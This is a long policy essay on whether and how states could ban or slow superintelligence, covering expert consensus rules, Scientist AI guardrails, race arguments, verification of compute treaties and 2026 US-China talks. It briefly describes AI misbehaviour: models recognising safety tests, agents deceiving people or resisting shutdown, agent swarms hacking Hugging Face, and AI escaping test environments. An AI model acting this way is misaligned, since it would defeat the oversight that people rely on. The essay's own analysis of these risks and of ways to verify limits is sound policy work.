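Some campaigners want permission to build the most powerful AI systems to depend on expert agreement that they are safe. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* proposes banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The institute says it wants to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. One vague sentence that many people can sign works well for that purpose, but it would need much more detail to serve as a treaty rule.

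Scientists might be able to judge that someone *can* build superintelligence safely, but to judge that developers *will* do so, they would also have to know whether every developer would use the safe method, which depends on law, commercial pressure and inspection. Read strictly, the word "will" would therefore require experts to agree on a safety approach and on verification before governments could lift the ban.

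The statement does not name anyone to certify the consensus. The UN panel is the obvious candidate, but its mandate is to be policy-relevant without prescribing policy, and it is not allowed to consider military uses. Under the panel's rule for its own reports, members affirm their general agreement, and each may dissent on particular points. This is a reasonable definition of broad consensus, but it suits a survey of the evidence better than a yes-or-no decision on whether a dangerous project may proceed.

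Suppose the panel took on the job anyway. Two of its 40 members are American and two are Chinese. If certification required 90% of the votes, or 36, the panel could approve a method over the objections of all four. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept that as a consensus. If certification had to be unanimous, one stubborn or badly informed member could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Requiring a majority of the experts from each leading country would solve the first problem, but it would give each national group a veto and its government a reason to pressure its experts. A government that was behind in AI development might want its experts to find fault with every method until it had caught up.

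Supporters of the ban may not mind a minority veto, because they think a wrong approval would be far worse than a long delay. A bigger problem for them is that a majority could approve a safety method too soon, since many of the people best qualified to judge it work for companies that would profit from its approval. The ozone panel's organisers reduced a similar bias by recruiting engineers from firms that would have to use the substitutes. An AI panel might recruit from insurers, or from companies that use AI systems but do not build them.

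Even honest experts can all make the same mistake, as the scientists at Geneva did in 1958 when they relied on first motion to identify explosions. If a model had learned to recognise a safety test, 40 experts who trusted that test would give no more protection than one. Agreeing on the test before anyone knew the result would help, for example by requiring teams from rival countries to each try to break the method and publish what they found. Some dangers might still appear only in a system more powerful than any yet built, so satisfying a strict test may require taking some of the risk that the ban is meant to prevent.

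Public support, the other half of the condition, looks easier to measure. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. But opinion could change quickly if experts announced that the safety problem was solved, in which case public support would also depend on expert judgement.

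### A demonstrated method as a common standard

Experts with a working method for making AI safe could offer more than a warning. Rivals could compare the method's cost with the risk of doing without it and write its requirements into an agreement, as the ozone negotiators did with the engineers' figures. A cheap method might also turn a race into a coordination game. Two research efforts show that such a method is still far off.

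Most leading AI companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and co-authors, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and report how uncertain each answer was. A system with no goals of its own should have no motive to deceive people or resist shutdown, but nobody has shown that a very capable system of this kind would stay free of goals.

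A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Rivals could then bargain over the acceptable probability without agreeing on how to build an agent, much as the superpowers bargained over a magnitude threshold for nuclear tests. But they would have to trust the estimates, and trust in estimates was also a problem in the test ban negotiations.

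Bengio and his co-authors described the guardrail as protection against agents that people might build despite the risks, so they evidently did not expect everyone to switch to the safer design. They did not present it as a solution to the race. In a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote that even if scientists knew how to control such systems, the world would still lack the political institutions to stop people from abusing them. Companies are also investing in agents because customers want software that does the work, and a developer that sold only answers could lose much of the market.

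Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for a second approach, called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, wanted AI systems to supply a mathematical proof with each solution they proposed. If the task was to balance an electricity grid, for example, the proof would show that the plan kept the grid within set limits. Engineers would first have to model the grid mathematically and state the limits exactly.

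Unlike ordinary testing, this approach would not require rivals to trust the developer. Checking a proof takes much less effort than finding one, so a suspicious government could run the check on its own computers. But a proof applies to the real world only if the model behind it is accurate, and rivals could argue about the model, as American and Soviet scientists argued about their data in 1959. A power grid is also much easier to describe mathematically than everything a general-purpose AI system might do to its users.

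ARIA had planned to fund a new organisation to develop the machine learning side of the programme, but later shifted its emphasis towards mathematical tools that others could use to specify and check what their systems do. These tools may be useful to more people than the original system would have been. However, they do not give negotiators the demonstration that would help them most, which is a capable general system doing valuable work at a competitive price, within limits that outsiders can verify.

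### Staying ahead for the sake of safety

Confidence in safety can also be a reason to race. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was optimistic that researchers could solve the technical problem of controlling superhuman AI. He wanted the United States to get well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. On this view, the dangers are a close race, in which neither side has time to be careful, and a victory for the wrong side. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which states that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply, supports the concern about close races. That does not make trying to pull ahead safe, because the rival can speed up too.

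Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a version of the argument that applies to companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed ways the company seemed to be racing. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry. He says that, in his experience, this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China partly because they would let democracies negotiate safety agreements "from a position of strength". Calvin also quotes a blunter comment from the company, "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei conceded Anthropic could have handled better.

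Amodei supports his case by listing what Anthropic has given up for safety, which is unusually concrete evidence of the trade-off between safety and performance. The company's filters against biological weapons also block a lot of legitimate biology, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. He was defending his company as it prepared to sell shares to the public, so he had reason to stress its sacrifices.

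The examples partly support him, since only a company with a lead could have used it to delay for four months. But if the race to the top worked as he describes, competitors would have copied the biological filters, and he reports that some of them used the filters to win customers instead. The international half of the argument has a similar weakness. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race and therefore little reason to make a deal, so a position of strength could replace the agreement it was supposed to produce.

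A company can conclude that it should race without believing that safety is solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) describes how Anthropic's 2026 safety policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Anthropic's risk reports also distinguish the total danger a model poses from the danger it adds to what competitors' models already pose. The added danger is relevant to one company's choice because stopping alone would not remove competitors' models. But if five companies each looked only at the danger they added, they could all find it small while the total was large. In September 2026, while METR was measuring how much faster Anthropic had become, Anthropic's Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI.

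### Governments or scientists in charge

An expert body has to be independent enough for its findings to be worth having, and close enough to governments for them to pay attention. The four joint texts balance these aims differently. The International Dialogues answer to no government, so their members can speak frankly, but governments can ignore what they say. Writers have full control over the content of the International AI Safety Report, but the British government commissioned it, and its secretariat is inside Britain's AI Security Institute. A government that distrusted Britain could cite these ties to dismiss a finding it didn't like.

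The UN panel has the broadest political base. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres called it "fully independent" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). That fairly describes how the panel writes its reports, since its members do not represent their governments, but governments decided who would sit on it and what it could discuss.

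Broad participation gives the panel a standing that a group of only rich countries would lack. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) noted that the report's authors came from all five of the UN's regional groups. The panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so many governments could not negotiate on equal terms without advice like the panel's.

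More government control would probably also change the questions. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Poorer countries have good reasons to put capacity first, but similar demands for technical aid made the biological weapons talks of the 1990s harder to conclude.

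The contrast between the ozone and biological weapons panels suggests that expert panels work better when governments set a specific question and leave the experts to write the answer, although the two panels also faced problems of very different difficulty. For AI, governments would have to ask a narrower question than whether AI is safe, such as whether a particular method keeps a particular type of system under control, and at what cost.

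However an expert body is arranged, it will not help much if one of the main rivals rejects it. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). According to the panel's own report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. The two American scientists on the panel may sign it, but their government voted against the panel. The panel's mandate also excludes the military uses of AI that the rivals fear most from each other.

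## Verifying AI agreements and the response of states and firms

Two governments could agree to pause development of advanced AI even if they doubted that anyone could make it safe, but each would want to know that the other had stopped. Researchers who have studied this problem since about 2023 think outsiders could verify limits on large AI projects if governments admitted inspectors to their data centres or first funded years of engineering. So far, governments have discussed measures that need no inspectors.

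### Finding the chips and learning what they do

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors would have to know where advanced AI chips are, check that those chips are not being used for a forbidden training run, and confirm that the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses.

They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because new chips are easier to follow and a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the central component of all AI chips, though he called this speculative.

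The simplest way to track chips is to send inspectors to count them, install cameras and return later to check. Engineers could instead build chips that report their location by answering coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This reveals only a rough location, which protects the owner's secrets. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and an owner who extracts that key can have another device answer in the chip's place. If the owner is a government, it may have engineers good enough to do this.

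It is harder to tell what a chip is computing. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates, while a finished model only has to take in and send out text to answer users. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict the group's links to the outside. The group could still run existing models but would be of little use in a large training run. This method needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Developers could also keep records of their chips' work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre would be hard to achieve.

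The vast majority of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them. One of the more promising is a tamper-proof processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, and one version would probably take less than two years to design and test. Scher and Thiergart still concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access could often substitute for the missing devices.

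This conclusion depends on governments' consent. The report assumes strong political support for cooperation, but inspectors have to see more when their instruments can do less. Coe and Vaynman argued that governments refuse arms control because inspectors would see too much. In 1963 the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year. The low-technology option for AI would put foreign cameras in the buildings that hold a country's most valuable models. Better devices could therefore make an agreement more acceptable even if they caught no more violations than inspectors would.

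### Six layers of checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how such methods could support one another. They reviewed the literature, looked for ways to defeat each method, and interviewed 18 specialists in fields from computer hardware to international relations. They assessed each method's effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. They used the interviews to find errors and answer technical questions, so the interviews do not establish a consensus among the specialists. Baker and colleagues grouped the better methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

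| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but technical problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
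| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use; may fail if the few people involved are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple; may fail if staff lie well |
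| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Possible without the rival's consent; hard for third parties to check |

A government that wants to cheat will probably choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. The government would build a hidden data centre, and the inspectors' skill with declarations would hardly matter. A second, independent way of finding hidden data centres that also worked 20% of the time would raise the chance of detection to 36% (1 − 0.8²). In Gan's model of a pause, catching about 32% of cheats in time was enough to make cheating unprofitable, so two weak layers could be sufficient with those payoffs. The second layer would add much less if it were likely to fail in the same cases as the first. For example, a secret project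 known only to a few loyal officials could evade both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

Baker and colleagues found that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined government could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Negotiators who needed an agreement soon would therefore have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, and it is unclear how well these work.

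### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require the coalition's approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller training runs would be unrestricted.

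DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the agreement's upper limit. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and at first inspectors would have continuing physical access to them.

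Rough arithmetic suggests that inspectors would have to watch data centres very closely. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours. Sixteen chips would take about four years to finish it, but a data centre with 10,000 chips would take less than two and a half days. That data centre has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so the forbidden run would use less than 8% of its monthly capacity. Even if inspectors could account for 97% of the work each month, the unexplained 3% would be enough for a violation within three months.

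Better algorithms would make small groups of chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in just over five months what now takes them four years. The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The coalition would check compliance with this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This may be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also examine permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

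In his talk, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because compliance looks hard to verify. He was also unsure whether small data centres could be found. Large ones are easy to spot, since one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home and 50,000 use as much as a town. Verifying the plan would therefore involve both an easier task, like detecting large nuclear tests, and a harder one, like finding a biological weapons laboratory.

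According to Scher and colleagues, the coalition might lift the restrictions once there was an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and once the field had been solving alignment problems for years. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single project under global supervision. Experts could examine the record of solved problems, whereas the Future of Life Institute's shorter formula gives them no such evidence to check. The agreement would still need a rule for deciding when a consensus exists.

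Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that governments are unwilling to. Their plan is broader than the system Baker and colleagues studied, which covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues excluded smaller projects partly because monitoring them would intrude more on ordinary computing. That narrower scope may suit a rule that developers must test their largest models, but a ban meant to last for decades has to allow for progress in algorithms.

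Other critics reject a sweeping treaty as the goal. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that each country needs to know only enough about the other's fears and safety work that suspicion doesn't become a justification for recklessness. That would be much easier to arrange than a treaty, but it would not stop a government that understood the danger and chose to race anyway.

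### Technical work in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception. The framework's designers said this level was not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Rivals who expected each other to cheat would probably want something close to this level, so experts who call inspection "feasible" need to specify which kind they mean.

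*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for a machine learning conference in Seoul, proposes recording evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could then watch one connection instead of thousands of chips. The record would help them check a developer's declarations, but it would not reveal computers the developer had kept secret.

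Some proposed ways of hiding computers have had little serious study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models under the sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site. Studying such ideas early is useful because opponents of an agreement can use an untested method of evasion to argue against it. During the nuclear test ban talks, American officials worried for years that explosions could be muffled in huge underground cavities, before anyone knew how hard it would be to dig one.

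Export controls could give inspectors some practice without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses ways for the United States to check where its chips go and who uses them. Auditors could direct a live video tour of a data centre, compare a buyer's stated use with its line of business, or examine what cloud companies provide to their customers. The paper rates the first two methods as relatively established and the third as novel, and suggests that future AI agreements could use the same methods. But China might distrust methods the United States developed to keep chips away from it.

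According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also urged the American government, in an open letter, to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They treated feasibility as something governments should pay to achieve, much as the Berkner panel did in 1959 when it recommended more research on detecting nuclear tests.

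### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year pause. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his government had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with tracking chips, so the two governments had set aside the subject they would most need to discuss before negotiating one.

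President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up the channel at the White House a few days later (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel needs no verification because each government decides what to report. It could prevent a panic if one country's AI system caused damage in the other, but it gives little protection against a government that wants to hide an incident.

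In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The report of his speech mentions no expert finding that AI can be made safe or that an agreement can be verified. Recent incidents probably mattered more. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says that such incidents made calls for common safety standards more urgent. No public statement shows that this attack led to the channel.

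Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him and also cites a Chinese account, in which Xi asked more generally that AI remain under human control. Such an agreement would be very hard to verify, since an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. Bessent also spoke of "superintelligence", but the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the "superintelligence" dialogue is not necessarily about the systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

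Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Because this objection is based on rivalry, a finding that verification works would answer it only if he also believed that an agreement would leave the United States in a strong position.

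Rivalry also shapes the Chinese position. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, The Korea Times reports. This fear had some basis in American policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Export controls can improve the prospects for an agreement because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, fewer governments would have to take part in verification if fewer countries had advanced chips. But the controls also give China a reason to suspect any American proposal to monitor chips.

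Specialists in China and the United States increasingly name the same dangers from AI, but the two countries have not yet developed a shared way of checking on developers. A Chinese technical committee's safety framework lists AI systems that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that the framework is only guidance, and that Chinese rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. American companies are not required to give independent evaluators such a role either, although some of their leaders have called for such a requirement.

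### Anthropic's reasons for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

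Amodei also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argued that researchers could use extra time well now because current models are a rich source of evidence. He thus supported slowing down partly on the grounds that safety research can succeed, which is a judgement about feasibility. That judgement was his own, not a consensus, and he put incidents and speed first in his explanation.

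Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that promises of restraint could be verified. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. Baker and colleagues had suggested using companies' voluntary commitments as pilots for verification, and Anthropic's is one of the closest examples so far. An evaluator inside a company could confirm that it had delayed a project, but this would be of little use to a foreign government unless it trusted the evaluator or had its own evaluator there.

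On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company needed at least six weeks to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment, and no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining because it judged its own safeguards inadequate for the next model, not because experts had agreed on a method that worked.

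*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software blogger on techtrenches.dev, points out that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the new one. It notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where it gave protection against theft as the reason. The blogger accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but suspects that the later announcement served to advertise the company after its shares began trading. Whatever the motive, competitors cannot observe the pause, and if they doubt that it is real, they have no more reason to slow down than before.

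Political pressure was growing at the same time. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). There is no documented link between the bill and Anthropic's delay.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic's strategy depends on this claim being true.

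Whether a treaty is necessary depends partly on how long it will take to make AI safe, which is disputed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

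Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year delay would use up even the longest of those leads, and a two-year delay would require China to slow down too, unless the United States first widened the gap. Amodei hopes that export controls will preserve the lead while the two countries negotiate about safety. China has opposed the newest controls, and its officials would have to accept foreign checks on the chips the country already has.
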